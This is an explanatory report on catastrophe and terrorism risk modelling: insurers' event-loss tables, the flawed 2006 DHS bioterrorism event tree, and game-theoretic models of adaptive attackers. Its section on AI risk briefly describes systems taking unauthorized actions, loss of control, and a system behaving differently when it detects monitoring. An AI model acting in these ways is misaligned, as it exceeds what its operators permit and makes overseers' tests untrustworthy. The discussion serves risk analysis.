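# Terrorism, catastrophe and insurance risk models and their use for AI

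## How is catastrophe risk measured?

Catastrophe risk modelling estimates losses from events that are too rare and too costly for ordinary insurance statistics, such as hurricanes, earthquakes, terrorist attacks, pandemics and large computer failures. Insurers use the estimates to set premiums and decide how much money to keep in reserve, and governments use them to decide where to spend on protection. Researchers and underwriters have recently begun to apply the same methods to artificial intelligence.

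The first computer models of this kind date from the late 1980s, and they became standard because of Hurricane Andrew, which struck Florida in 1992. Until then, most insurers judged hurricane risk from their own past claims. Modelling firms projected insured losses from Andrew of up to $13 billion, a figure that insurers working from claims records did not believe. The final bill was $15.5 billion, and it helped push several insurers into insolvency. NAIC (2024), the association of US state insurance regulators, gives this account in a draft of its *Catastrophe Modeling Primer*, and cautions that past claims may well overstate the risk in the years just after a great hurricane. A few decades of claims are too short a sample, so estimates based on them can be too high or too low.

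### The four parts of a catastrophe model

A catastrophe model replaces the short historical record of catastrophes with a long simulated one. The World Bank's introductory note *Catastrophe Risk Models* (2025) divides such a model into four modules.

The hazard module contains tens or hundreds of thousands of simulated events, each with an annual rate and a map of its intensity (wind speed, flood depth, ground shaking) at every place it affects. Modellers build these events from physics and geology as well as history, so the set includes storms that have never happened but could. The exposure module lists the properties at risk, with their addresses, construction types and values. The vulnerability module contains curves that convert intensity into damage. The financial module applies the terms of the insurance contracts to determine who pays.

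A simulated hurricane might bring sustained winds of 150 kilometres an hour to a warehouse worth $10 million. If the curve for that kind of building gives 50% damage at that speed, the damage is $5 million. Under a policy with a deductible of $1 million and a limit of $3 million, the insurer pays $3 million and the owner bears the other $2 million. The computer repeats this for every insured building, adds up the results and moves on to the next storm. The output is an event loss table, in which each row gives one event's annual rate and total loss.

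Errors enter at every step. The World Bank rates the uncertainty in the vulnerability module as high, because relatively few events have tested any given type of building. When an insurer does not know a property's age or construction, the model uses default assumptions. The NAIC warns that results for the same portfolio can differ widely between models, and that a new version of a model can change its results dramatically.

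### From a table of events to a curve

Real event tables are enormous, but three events are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Loss from the event | Annual rate | Rate × loss | Annual rate of a loss at least this large | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 0.001 | $2 million | 0.001 | about 1,000 years |
| $100 million | 0.02 | $2 million | 0.021 | about 48 years |
| $10 million | 0.1 | $1 million | 0.121 | about 9 years |

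The average annual loss is the expected loss per year over all modelled events. Here it is $5 million, the sum of the third column. Insurers start from this figure when they set a premium, then add their expenses, taxes, profit and the cost of capital. Hardly any single year has a loss close to the average, and in this example almost nine years in ten have no loss.

To build the exceedance probability curve, Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology*, the documentation of an open-source modelling platform, describes sorting the events from the largest loss to the smallest. The modeller then adds up their rates, starting with the largest loss. The two largest events are the only ones that cause losses of $100 million or more, so the combined rate for losses of that size is 0.021 a year. If events occur independently, the chance of at least one such loss in a year is 1 − e^(−0.021), or 2.08%. The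 inverse of that probability is the return period, 48 years. Repeating the calculation for every loss size gives the full curve, which shows the chance of at least one loss that large in a year.

A return period is an average interval. The chance of at least one "48-year" loss in any ten years is about 19%, and two such losses can occur in consecutive years.

There are two kinds of exceedance curve. An occurrence curve shows the chance that the largest single event of the year exceeds a given loss, and an aggregate curve shows the chance that the year's total does. In the example, the chance that one event costs more than $100 million is 0.1%, because only the $2 billion event does. The chance that the year's total exceeds $100 million is about 0.3%, because a $100 million event and a $10 million event may also happen in the same year. Modelers can add up the average annual losses for different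 perils but not their exceedance curves, because the worst year for earthquakes is rarely the worst year for storms.

Probable maximum loss is the loss at a chosen return period. For a 200-year return period, it is the smallest loss that has no more than a 0.5% chance of being exceeded in a year. In this example, the 100-year and 200-year figures are both $100 million. The name is misleading, since the worst loss in the table is 20 times as large. US regulators use 100-year figures for hurricanes and earthquakes when they calculate how much capital an insurer must hold.

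The $2 billion event supplies 40% of the average annual loss, although it will probably not occur in the lifetime of anyone who relies on the model. (The US government's bioterrorism assessment also divides by the total to calculate each biological agent's "relative risk", according to the National Academies' *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*.) The $100 million event also supplies 40%, so the same percentage error in either rate would change the average annual loss by the same amount. However, the rate of the $2 billion event is harder to estimate. A century of records should contain about two of the $100 million events, enough for a rough estimate, but has a 90% chance of containing no $2 billion event. If the true rate of the $2 billion event were three times higher, there would still be a 74% chance of a century without one, so its absence from the records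 barely helps distinguish between the two rates.

Tripling the rate of the $2 billion event raises the average annual loss from $5 million to $9 million, and multiplying the rate by ten raises the loss to $23 million. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found that uncertainty of this size, a factor of 3 to 10 or even more, is not uncommon in mature risk assessments. The 200-year probable maximum loss stays at $100 million until the rate of the largest event passes about 0.005 per year, then jumps to $2 billion, so an insurer that watched only that figure would have no warning.

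### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Security agencies calculated risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence, instead of simulating a catalogue of events. *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), from the US policy research institute RAND, defines the three terms precisely. Threat is the probability that someone attacks a specific target in a specific way during a specified period. Vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds in causing damage, given that it occurs. Consequence is the expected damage from a successful attack. If a site has a 2% chance of being attacked each year, half of such attacks would succeed, and a successful one would cost $200 million, the risk is 0.02 × 0.5 × $200 million, or $2 million a year.

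That figure is an average annual loss for one target and one kind of attack. But the two fields define "vulnerability" differently. In an insurer's model it is the degree of damage at a given intensity, while in the security formula it is the chance of any damage.

The formula is practical because it puts an airport and an electrical substation on the same scale and links each kind of defence to the term it reduces. Intelligence work lowers threat, guards and stronger walls lower vulnerability, and emergency preparation lowers consequence. RAND acknowledged that the terms are not equally reliable. Engineers can study whether a wall will stand and how far a chemical will drift, but estimates of threat depend on terrorists' goals and capabilities, and experts frequently disagree about those.

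The National Research Council accepted the formula as a way of breaking risk into parts but rejected the multiplication, which it called "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism, because the three terms are not independent. Suppose guards protect a site on half the days of the year, and attacks always fail when they are present and always succeed when they are absent. Averaged over the year, vulnerability is 50%. With a 2% annual chance of attack, the formula gives a 1% chance of a successful one. But an attacker who watches the site will come on an unguarded day, so the true figure is 2%. An analyst could correct this example by estimating vulnerability on the days when attacks actually happen, but the council added that feedback, in which a choice about one term changes the others, cannot be represented so simply. Cox (2008) had already argued in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat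 × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that such limitations can undermine the formula's use for its main purpose, deciding where to spend money on protection.

### Why an earthquake has a rate and an attack may not

Catastrophe risk is hard to measure because there are few or no past events, and because some events are caused by an intelligent adversary, meaning an attacker who observes defences and changes plans in response.

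Natural hazards have only the difficulty of sparse records, and specialists have found partial remedies for it. The standard earthquake model, which the National Research Council credits to Cornell in 1968, divides a region into source zones, gives each zone a rate and a distribution of magnitudes, and calculates how the shaking weakens on its way to a site. Small earthquakes are common enough to count, and geology helps with the large ones. For rivers, where measurements may cover only 50 to 100 years, hydrologists extend the record with traces that ancient floods left in the landscape. A 1,000-year flood remains very uncertain even so. But all this evidence bears on one physical process, and that process takes no notice of what people build. (Climate change and construction upstream can alter a river's behaviour, which is a serious problem, though a different one.)

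That assumption fails when the threat is an attacker. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Risk Lexicon* (DHS, 2010) uses the term "adaptive risk" for threats that people cause intentionally, because people can change their behaviour in response to protective measures. An analyst can estimate the value of a levee by running a flood model with and without it, because the river carries the same amount of water either way. Estimating the value of airport screening is harder, because the analyst would have to know how many people would attempt an attack if screening ended, which can't be determined from the number of attempts made under screening. DHS concludes that a calculation that assumes no defences and ignores the adversary's response is a poor approximation of the real risk.

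An attack rate depends on both attackers and defences. Ten years with few or no attacks may mean that few people want to attack, or that many do and the defences deter them. In the first case, the defences are a waste of money. A record collected under the same defences can't distinguish the two cases, however long it is.

Protection can change losses from natural hazards too. The National Research Council notes that better flood defences encourage building on the flood plain, which increases the damage when a flood comes. But analysts can count new houses much more easily than they can observe the intentions of an attacker who has not yet acted. For those, modellers mostly use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from specialists where data are missing. Insurers' terrorism models, such as the one described in *Managing the Risk of Terrorism?* (Woo, 2004),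 let users switch between several outlooks for the threat.

### What an estimate of AI risk is for

Estimates of the risk from an AI system usually inform one of four decisions, each of which requires a different number. A developer deciding whether to deploy a model needs a probability of serious harm to compare with a limit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, used to set such limits. A developer choosing between safeguards needs to know how much each one would change the expected loss. A company deciding how much capital to hold needs the far end of the exceedance curve, and an underwriter setting a premium needs the average annual loss. The same error can matter for one decision and not for another. If every estimate is three times too high, the safeguards will still be ranked correctly, but a premium based on the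 estimates will be far too high.

Cybersecurity offers a precedent for stating risk in money. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points to FAIR, a leading framework in that field, which uses repeated random simulation to estimate expected loss in dollars a year. Data on AI risk are so scarce that *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) relies on expert elicitation. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues doubt that waiting for claims will help much. They observe that the length of task an AI agent can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months, so a table of past losses would describe systems that customers no longer use.

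The two difficulties do not affect all kinds of AI loss equally. Misuse is harm that a person does with the help of an AI system, for example by using it to break into a computer network. The intelligent adversary is then a human being, so all the points above about attack rates apply.

Accidental failure is harm that a system does while carrying out the job it was given. Trout and colleagues cite chatbots that invented refund policies in 2022 and lawsuits over deaths from 2025 onwards. This kind of harm is the closest to what motor insurance covers, because no opponent is trying to exploit the system's weaknesses and claims can in principle build up into a usable record, if the next version of the system behaves enough like the last.

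Unauthorized action is harm from steps an AI system takes on its own, which neither its operator nor its user asked for or permitted. Trout and colleagues place the extreme case, loss of control, among the risks that will need purpose-built institutions to cover them. Unauthorized action fits awkwardly into the older DHS vocabulary, which reserves "adaptive risk" for threats from humans and uses "accidental hazard" for negligence, error and unintended failure. Whether a modeller should treat such a system as a faulty machine or as an adversary depends on whether it behaves differently when it detects monitoring. If it doesn't, failures in testing are a fair guide to failures in use. If it does, a clean test record doesn't show how it will behave unmonitored, just as ten years without an attack under airport screening don't show how many attacks there would be without screening.

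## How did the US government estimate bioterrorism risk, and was the method sound?

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first assessment of bioterrorism risk, which ranked 28 biological agents by the deaths that terrorists might be expected to cause with each. Bioterrorism involves an intelligent adversary, and there were hardly any past attacks to count. A presidential directive of April 2004 had called for such assessments every two years, to guide spending on research, planning and preparedness. The Battelle Memorial Institute, a contract research organisation in Ohio, carried out the assessment.

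The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) asked a committee of the National Research Council to review the method. The committee concluded in 2008 that nobody should base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected its faults. DHS replied that most of the committee's conclusions were technically supported and that it had already acted on several. But it rejected the conclusion that the assessment shouldn't be used until corrected, the four recommendations behind that conclusion, and the claim of widespread mathematical errors. The government had classified the assessment, so the best public description of the model is a chapter of the review, *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*.

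### How the event tree worked

An event tree splits an event into successive steps and gives each branch a probability. The probability of a path is the product of its branch probabilities. Engineers had used event trees since the 1970s to study nuclear reactor accidents, and DHS adapted the technique to terrorism.

The department's tree had 17 stages. The first stage had four possible rates at which terrorists would start attacks. The second had eight kinds of target and the third had 28 biological agents, so the first three stages alone made 4 × 8 × 28 = 896 paths. Later stages covered the attackers' preparations, the attack and its detection. Five stages were chances for the authorities to notice or stop the plot, and the rest represented decisions by the attackers. Separate models then estimated the deaths at the end of each path, taking account of the size of the release, the spread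 of disease and medical treatment.

A path's contribution to the risk is its probability multiplied by the deaths it leads to. According to the National Research Council, if terrorists used the agent in question, a typical path had a probability of about one in ten billion and led to tens of thousands of deaths or more. With 20,000 deaths, such a path adds two millionths of an expected death. The trees ranged from 1,184 paths for one agent to 192,928 for another.

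Battelle's analysts ran the calculation for one agent at a time. They assumed terrorists had chosen that agent, drew a value for each branch probability from a range, and worked out the resulting distribution of deaths. After 500 draws, they weighted each agent's results by the chance that terrorists would choose it. They then divided the weighted results by the total risk from all 28 agents, so that the agents' average risks added up to 1.

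### Where the probabilities came from

An agent's tree could in theory have 350 million paths. Many branches shared the same values, but the tree still needed thousands of separate probabilities. A group of experts agreed on an expected probability for each branch and, as the National Research Council understood it, sometimes also gave a range. Most of these experts worked at Battelle, according to the documents the committee saw. In its reply to the review, DHS (2008) says that intelligence analysts made the judgments about terrorists' decisions, and that they had some information about what real groups were doing.

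The ranges are less informative than they look. In the attachments to that reply, DHS (2008) acknowledges that the experts rarely gave enough information to determine how widely a probability should vary. When they did not, the analysts chose the widest spread that still had a single peak, so the error bars reflected the analysts' rule and little of the experts' uncertainty. DHS (2008) also defends the ranges on the ground that the distributions elicited from experts were typically quite wide, which is hard to reconcile with how rarely the experts gave enough information to determine the width.

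The experts' views about which agent terrorists would choose had a large effect on the ranking. They gave three of the 28 agents a combined 80% probability of being chosen. An agent with a 40% chance of being chosen has the same risk score as one that has a 1% chance but would kill 40 times as many people per attack. The assessment's executive summary gave readers no way to judge how far an agent's rank depended on these probabilities, so the National Research Council wanted the main chart to show them beside the risk scores.

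### Attackers' choices as chance events

The central criticism was that the tree treated a terrorist's decision like the failure of a valve. The probability of each choice stayed the same whatever the defender did and whatever the attack would achieve. The National Research Council pointed out that if scientists discovered an agent was far deadlier than they had thought, the model's estimate of deaths would rise, but the probability that terrorists would choose that agent would not change. The committee argued that for a decision this complex, the probability of each choice should be derived from an analysis of the attacker's aims and options, whereas DHS had asked experts to supply it at the start.

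Holding attack probabilities fixed can overstate the benefit of a defence. Suppose experts give a group a 70% chance of attacking target A, where it would kill 100 people, and a 30% chance of attacking target B, where it would kill 50. The expected toll is 85. A new defence would reduce deaths at A to 20. With the probabilities unchanged, the expected toll falls to 29, so the defence appears to save 56 lives. But if the group notices the defence and attacks B instead, 50 people die and the saving is only 35.

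DHS answered that the experts had already accounted for an intelligent adversary. Analysts had discussed terrorists' aims and decisions before giving their probabilities, and by the department's account one committee member, Stephen Pollock, agreed at a meeting in February 2007 that this was entirely possible. DHS also objected to the committee's proposed alternatives, which model the attacker's decision. It said they assumed that terrorists know which choices will do the most damage, which even the US government can't always predict after a decade of modelling. Terrorists act on what they expect to happen, and DHS had no data on their expectations.

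The department also commissioned support from two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, and published their note as an attachment. They argued that every probability, in engineering as well as terrorism, depends on what people know and do at the time. Analysts can therefore estimate probabilities from current defences and attackers' current aims, then update them when the defences change. Ezell and co-authors developed this defence in a 2010 journal article. Ezell and von Winterfeldt also polled seven specialists. Five agreed that event trees are useful for terrorism risk, and the two with reservations about relying on them alone wanted to keep them and add other methods. But the seven did not necessarily know the 2006 assessment, so they were judging event trees in general. Their answers are evidence against ruling out event trees, but they don't show that DHS had applied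 the technique well.

Ezell and von Winterfeldt are right that an event tree can describe the risk under a given set of defences, provided the experts thought through the attacker's decision. The committee saw no evidence that they had done so in enough depth, and DHS's assurance that they discussed it is not enough to show that they did. The larger problem is using the tree to choose between defences, which matters because the directive had asked for an assessment that would guide investment. Every option might change the attacker's choices, so the experts would have to revise their probabilities for each one. That would be a lot of work, because there are thousands of probabilities per agent.

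The committee's alternatives also need expert judgment about what attackers want and believe. The National Research Council considered the sources and reliability of such data outside the scope of its review. It therefore showed that the department's method was inadequate for choosing defences, but not that another method would predict attacks better.

One argument against the method was weak. In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio et al., 2008), five members of the committee applied the method to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They wrote that experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center and to the use of airliners, and that multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. But any scenario described in enough detail has a small probability. An event tree adds up all the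 paths, so the total can be large even when each path contributes very little. The 2001 attacks would be a good objection to a tree that left out such a path or gave it far too low a probability.

### A mistake in counting repeated attacks

The clearest mathematical error concerned terrorists who succeed once and try again. Suppose each further attack succeeds with probability *p*, and the series ends at the first failure. The expected number of successful attacks, including the first, is 1 + *p* + *p*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *p*). If *p* is one half, the expected number is two.

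The 2006 report gave the formula 1 + *p*/(1 + *p*)². It can't be right, because it gives 1.25 when *p* is 1, even though the attacks would then never stop. The committee pointed this out during a visit to Battelle in October 2006. Later briefing papers contained a different formula, 1 + *p*/(1 − *p*)², which is also wrong.

| Chance that each further attack succeeds | Correct number of attacks | Formula in the 2006 report | Formula in the later briefing |
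|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 2.27 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| 0.64 | 2.78 | 1.24 | 5.94 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.25 | 91 |

The National Research Council illustrated the problem with *p* at 0.9, a value it said it had chosen for explanation. At that value, the two formulas are wrong by factors of about eight and nine, in opposite directions. DHS replied that the formula in its report was a misprint, but admitted that its calculations had used the other incorrect formula. The average values of *p* in the model were 0.64 for attacks prepared in the United States and 0.56 for those prepared abroad, so the error had multiplied the estimated risk by 2.14 and 1.71 respectively. That is serious for an estimate of absolute risk, but much smaller than the Council's illustration might suggest.

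DHS added that the mistake didn't affect its published results, because the factor applied to all 28 agents and dividing by the total cancelled it. The factor cancels only if it is the same for every agent, and the department's own two figures, 2.14 and 1.71, show that it depended on where the attack was prepared. But the difference between them is small on the logarithmic scale that DHS used to compare agents, so it probably didn't change the ranking much.

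The committee also objected to how the model combined losses from several attacks. It understood DHS to be multiplying the deaths from one attack by the expected number of attacks. Suppose each of two independent attacks has a 10% chance of killing 1,000 people and otherwise kills no one. Doubling the result of one attack gives a 10% chance of 2,000 deaths. The true chance of 2,000 deaths is 1%, and there is an 18% chance of 1,000. The average is 200 either way, but the exceedance curve is wrong, and so is anything that depends on the size of the worst outcomes. DHS replied that it had applied the multiplier to the frequency of attacks, not to the deaths per attack. That avoids the doubling, but the resulting curve shows only the losses per attack, not the combined losses from a series of attacks.

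The committee made both points because it doubted that a series of attacks could be modelled this way at all. It expected that after one detected attack, successful or not, every probability in the tree would change and analysts would have to start again. DHS noted that the model made later attacks harder by multiplying the chance of getting past each of three barriers by 0.9. Together these reduce the chance of success by about 27%, which seems small given that the country would have just suffered a biological attack.

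### Rankings without totals

Dividing each agent's risk by the total risk hid changes in the total. The National Research Council illustrated this with a hypothetical example. Suppose engineers built a cheap biological alarm the size of a smoke detector, and the public learned to take shelter when it sounded, so that expected deaths from every agent fell to a third of their previous level. The published results would not change, because each agent's share of the total would be the same as before.

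The division that hid the department's mistake in counting attacks would also hide a real fall in the danger, and it prevents anyone from comparing bioterrorism with other threats. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, called the DHS process a significant computational advance but criticised it for not indicating how worried people should be about bioterrorism relative to other kinds of terrorism or to infectious disease.

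DHS replied that its customers had asked for relative figures. A White House Homeland Security Council official had told the committee that he was satisfied with them, and removing the division would take "a push of a button". This is a fair answer to the charge of bad mathematics, since a ranking is enough for a customer with a fixed budget who wants to know which agent to study first. However, a ranking doesn't help anyone decide how large the budget should be.

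The department also produced emails from 2006 in which Pollock had helped its statisticians improve the relative figures, and asked how the committee could now reject those figures. But Pollock had helped with the calculation without endorsing its use. In the same emails, which the department attached to its reply, he wrote of the choice to look at relative contributions, "whether advisable or not -- but that's another issue".

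### More detail than the data could support

For contagious diseases, the assessment used a standard type of epidemic model that divides a population into people who are susceptible, exposed, infected or recovered, and calculates how many move from one group to the next. The National Research Council found that the data such a model needs do not exist for many of the agents, and that the model was more detailed than the evidence justified for any agent on the list, which made its results seem more precise than they were.

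DHS objected that the committee had reviewed the wrong model. DHS said the 2006 assessment had applied this method to only six of the 28 agents, and the briefing that the committee criticised had described plans for 2008. DHS also found that parts of the draft chapter closely followed an email from an outside epidemiologist, who said he had spent only an hour on the work. DHS had taken its own figures for infectious diseases from more than 2,800 articles. If this account is correct, the criticism applies to far fewer agents than the committee implied. It still has force for those six, because even a large literature on natural outbreaks may contain little information about deliberate ones.

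The two sides also disagreed about the ranges around each branch probability. The National Research Council showed that these ranges had no effect on the average risk. If an expert thinks a step has either a 10% or a 30% chance of happening, and finds the two equally plausible, the overall chance is 20%. A tree with 20% on that branch gives the same distribution of deaths. The committee recommended asking experts for a single probability instead, which would take less effort.

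DHS accepted the mathematics but kept the ranges. It argued that a single number per agent would encourage officials to read the results as an exact order from 1 to 28, whereas error bars showed which agents the assessment could tell apart. DHS had the better argument in principle, since the review itself wanted officials to see how uncertain the estimates were. But the error bars were a poor guide to that uncertainty. Analysts had often set the spreads by rule, as described above, and DHS left out uncertainty about consequences because, according to its documentation, including it would have taken too much computing. An agent's true range could therefore be much wider than the chart showed.

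### Use in decisions

Even a flawless ranking of agents would have been a poor guide to spending. The National Research Council gave the example of a cheap measure that protects against several infectious diseases, none ranked near the top. Officials who worked down the ranking would overlook it. The software made such ideas hard to test because, in the committee's experience, it was slow and needed its creators to run it. DHS partly disputed this, saying that the tree took only minutes to solve and that the consequence models took most of the time.

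The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment and Adding Risk Management* also examined whether DHS could repair the method. The 2006 assessment met none of the committee's recommendations, which is unsurprising because the committee had written them to correct the assessment's faults. The review found that a revised event tree could easily meet several of them, but that adapting it to help with decisions about defences would be "extremely difficult owing to model complexity".

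DHS pointed out that it had also run a simpler analysis, which scored agents against several criteria and confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. The committee barely mentioned this analysis. The agreement is some evidence that the ranking did not depend on the details of the tree. It is weaker evidence that the ranking was right, because DHS produced both analyses and the same mistaken beliefs could have affected both.

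The severity of the verdict surprised DHS. An interim report in early 2007 had called the method "adequate but incomplete", and DHS had agreed. The committee explained that it had taken a harsher view after reading the full assessment. DHS answered that it had sent copies to the chairman and another member in October 2006, months before the interim report, and that the committee had known since its first meeting how the assessment treated terrorists' choices. This is a reasonable complaint about the review process, but it does not affect whether the assessment treated those choices soundly.

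### Later editions

According to DHS, intelligence analysts working on its 2008 edition estimated the number of successful repeat attacks directly instead of using the faulty formula. The statisticians adopted more flexible distributions for the branch probabilities, and the department added indirect economic losses and damage to agriculture. Relative risk remained the main result. The committee had finished its deliberations before the new edition came out, but Parnell and colleagues wrote that none of the changes would alter the committee's findings.

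Another presidential directive had ordered DHS to produce an integrated assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats by June 2008 and to update it at least every two years. The National Research Council advised against extending the existing bioterrorism method to the other three threats, but DHS went ahead with integrated assessments. In 2010 the Council's wider review of DHS's risk analysis, which also rejected multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence, found that only the department's methods for natural disasters were adequate for supporting decisions. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that DHS give its staff more specific guidance on when and how to use the assessments.

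### What outsiders cannot check

The government classified the 2006 assessment as secret and released only portions for the review. The public can't see which agents ranked highest, what probabilities the experts gave, or the intelligence behind those judgments. Even the National Research Council committee, whose members could read the report, never learned the total by which DHS had divided the results, so it could not reproduce any of them or check them independently. DHS says, correctly, that it explained the procedure, but it did not give the total.

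Because the assessment was secret, the specialists who checked the committee's draft before publication could not read it. They had to rely on the committee's description, which DHS considered inaccurate. Some of the disagreements are factual. The committee wrote that the analysts drew each branch probability from its own separate distribution and then adjusted the last one to make the total equal 1. DHS denied this, citing appendices to the classified report that would let anyone with access settle the question quickly.

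## How can a model allow for an attacker who adapts?

To choose between defences, an analyst has to estimate what the attacker would do under each one. Operations researchers, decision analysts and statisticians have built models for this, which differ mostly in how much the attacker is assumed to know.

In a simple example, an attacker can reach a site by three routes, and a successful attack by any of them causes a loss of 100. Attacks succeed 50% of the time on route A, 30% on route B and 10% on route C. Experts expect 60% of attacks to use route A, 30% route B and 10% route C, so the expected loss per attack is 0.6 × 50 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 = 40. A strong lock would cut the success rate on route A to 5%. If the share of attacks on each route stays the same, the expected loss per attack falls to 13.

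Now suppose the attacker knows all the success rates and wants to do as much damage as possible. This attacker always uses route A before the lock is fitted, causing an expected loss of 50, and always uses route B afterwards, causing an expected loss of 30. The lock therefore reduces the expected loss by 20 per attack, less than the 27 calculated with fixed shares.

An error of that size can change which purchase looks best. Suppose the same money would buy two weaker locks, which cut route A to 25% and route B to 20%. With fixed shares, the expected loss with the weaker locks is 22, so the strong lock looks much better. But a well-informed attacker would stay with route A, and the loss would then be 25 with the weaker locks and 30 with the strong one, making the weaker locks the better purchase.

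### Planning for the worst attack

The simplest way to allow for adaptation is to assume that the attacker sees everything and chooses perfectly. Brown, Carlyle and Wood, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, proposed such a model in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments* (2008) to replace the department's event tree. The defender first buys a set of defences within a budget. The attacker observes the purchases and picks the most damaging attack. The defender then limits the harm with whatever the earlier purchases made available, such as a stockpile of vaccine. Brown, Carlyle and Wood argue that national-scale defences are too expensive to hide from taxpayers, and therefore from terrorists.

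Operations researchers call this defender-attacker-defender optimization. In a simplified notation, the problem is

min over *d*, max over *a*, min over *m* of [damage(*d*, *a*) − mitigation(*d*, *a*, *m*)],

where *d* is the set of defences, *a* the attack and *m* the response afterwards. The computer looks for the defences that leave the attacker's best option as harmless as possible, once the defender has responded to it.

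Their numerical example has three possible attacks, each of which does 10 units of expected damage if the defender buys nothing.

| Budget | Worst expected damage without a response | Worst expected damage with the best response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.5 |

A budget of 2 buys defences that reduce the damage from one attack from 10 to 5 and from another from 10 to 7. In this model, those defences alone don't reduce the damage the attacker does, because the attacker uses the third attack, which still does 10. An analyst who thought the three attacks equally likely would report that expected damage had fallen by more than a quarter.

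With a budget of 3, the three attacks do 6, 8 and 7 units of damage before any response. The defender can respond in two ways. One takes 1 unit off both the second and third attacks, and the other takes 2 units off the second only. Brown and colleagues assume that the defender cannot tell exactly which attack is under way. If the defender splits its effort equally between the two responses, the second and third attacks do 6.5 units each. The attacker's best plan is to choose between those two attacks at random with equal odds, because a defender who could predict the attack would pick the right response and hold the damage to 6.

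The model doesn't require attack probabilities. Experts instead estimate each side's resources and the expected damage for every pairing of a defence with an attack. If analysts cannot do that, the authors write, "we have no business doing risk analysis". The model produces a list of defences to buy, a curve showing the remaining damage at each budget, and the attack to expect once the defences are in place, which gives intelligence agencies something specific to watch for. The even odds in the example are the mixture of attacks that would be worst for the defender, not a forecast of what terrorists will do.

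The National Research Council called the model "very conservative" and approved of it for that reason. It cited a captured training manual as evidence that al-Qaeda wanted to maximize the same damage that the United States wanted to minimize. If an attacker has other aims or makes mistakes, the defender loses less than the model calculates. This guarantee holds only if the damage estimates are right and the list of attacks is complete.

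The guarantee also costs money. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) object in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* that planning for the most damaging attack requires expensive protection, when opponents are often less ruthless and calculating than such planning assumes. If a defender has good reason to think that attackers never inspect the locks, the defender should buy the strong lock for route A, but a worst-case model will recommend the other purchase.

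Detailed models are also hard to solve. According to Brown and colleagues, the department's event tree reduces to four alternations between attacker and defender, followed by one truly random event. They wrote that they lacked the technology to solve even three alternating stages of all-or-nothing choices. Analysts therefore have to merge stages and let the attacker divide effort among several attacks, which overstates what a real group could do.

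Hiding the response from the attacker can change the result, though the paper's advice on when to do so is tentative. If the response cuts the damage from every attack by the same percentage, the advice is to publicize it in the hope of deterring an attack, since there is no point in hiding it. If it works much better against some attacks than others, the paper's conjecture is that hiding it may steer the attacker towards the ones the defender can handle. The paper's own example supports this. With a budget of 3, an attacker who didn't know about the responses would choose the second attack, which appears to do damage of 8, and a defender who foresaw this could hold the damage to 6 instead of 6.5.

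### The attacker in a decision tree

A worst-case optimization mostly leaves out chance. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) keeps the same order of moves but adds chance events: whether the attack goes as planned, whether anyone detects it, and how bad the consequences are. The attacker knows what the defender has done so far but not how the chance events will turn out.

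The model is a decision tree, which looks like an event tree except that some branching points are choices. The analyst solves it backwards from the final outcomes. At a chance event, the analyst averages the branches, weighted by their probabilities. At an attacker's choice, the analyst keeps the branch with the highest expected damage, and at a defender's choice, the branch with the lowest. The output is the risk under present defences and how much each investment would reduce it.

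Parnell had proposed an earlier version, drawn from the terrorist's point of view, in which American countermeasures appear as chance events because the terrorist is unsure of them. The National Research Council liked it partly because the department could build it from the existing tree with commercial software. After each new defence, analysts would change the affected probabilities and run the tree again. It left out the stages for how often terrorists attack and whether they try again. Analysts could still use it to compare defences, but to estimate a loss per year they would have had to find the attack rate elsewhere.

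The 2010 article demonstrates the model on an illustrative bioterrorism problem with invented data, so the results show how the method behaves but can't be used to value a real defence. In Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk*, Parnell summarized the main finding, which is that treating an adversary's decisions as chance events can change the ranking of risks and may underestimate the total risk.

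Fixed shares will underestimate or at best match the loss from an attacker who knows the success rates and wants to cause the greatest loss, because an average of several losses can't be larger than the largest of them. In the three-route example, fixed shares gave a loss of 40, while the well-informed attacker caused 50. This result follows from the modeller's assumptions about the attacker and uses no evidence about terrorists. An attacker who preferred route C for some private reason would cause a loss of only 10.

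The paper accepted conventional probabilistic analysis for estimating attackers' capabilities, targets' vulnerabilities and the consequences of attacks, but not for attackers' choices. Its claim that "assessing probabilities of attacker decisions will not increase our security" goes too far. Suppose the strong lock is on route A, so that attacks there succeed only 5% of the time, while attacks on routes B and C succeed 30% and 29% of the time. A decision tree that gives the attacker a single known objective would predict that every attack takes route B, and a small correction to either estimate could switch that prediction to route C. The defender should prepare for both, and needs some way to express uncertainty about which one the attacker will choose.

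The attacker may also know things that the defender doesn't. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, stress that terrorists can research their options before they choose. Suppose each of two doors has a 50% chance of being unlocked, independently of the other. An intruder who picks a door blindly will get in half the time, but one who tries both handles will get in 75% of the time. A defender whose probabilities are sound can therefore still estimate the loss wrongly, because the intruder acts on better information.

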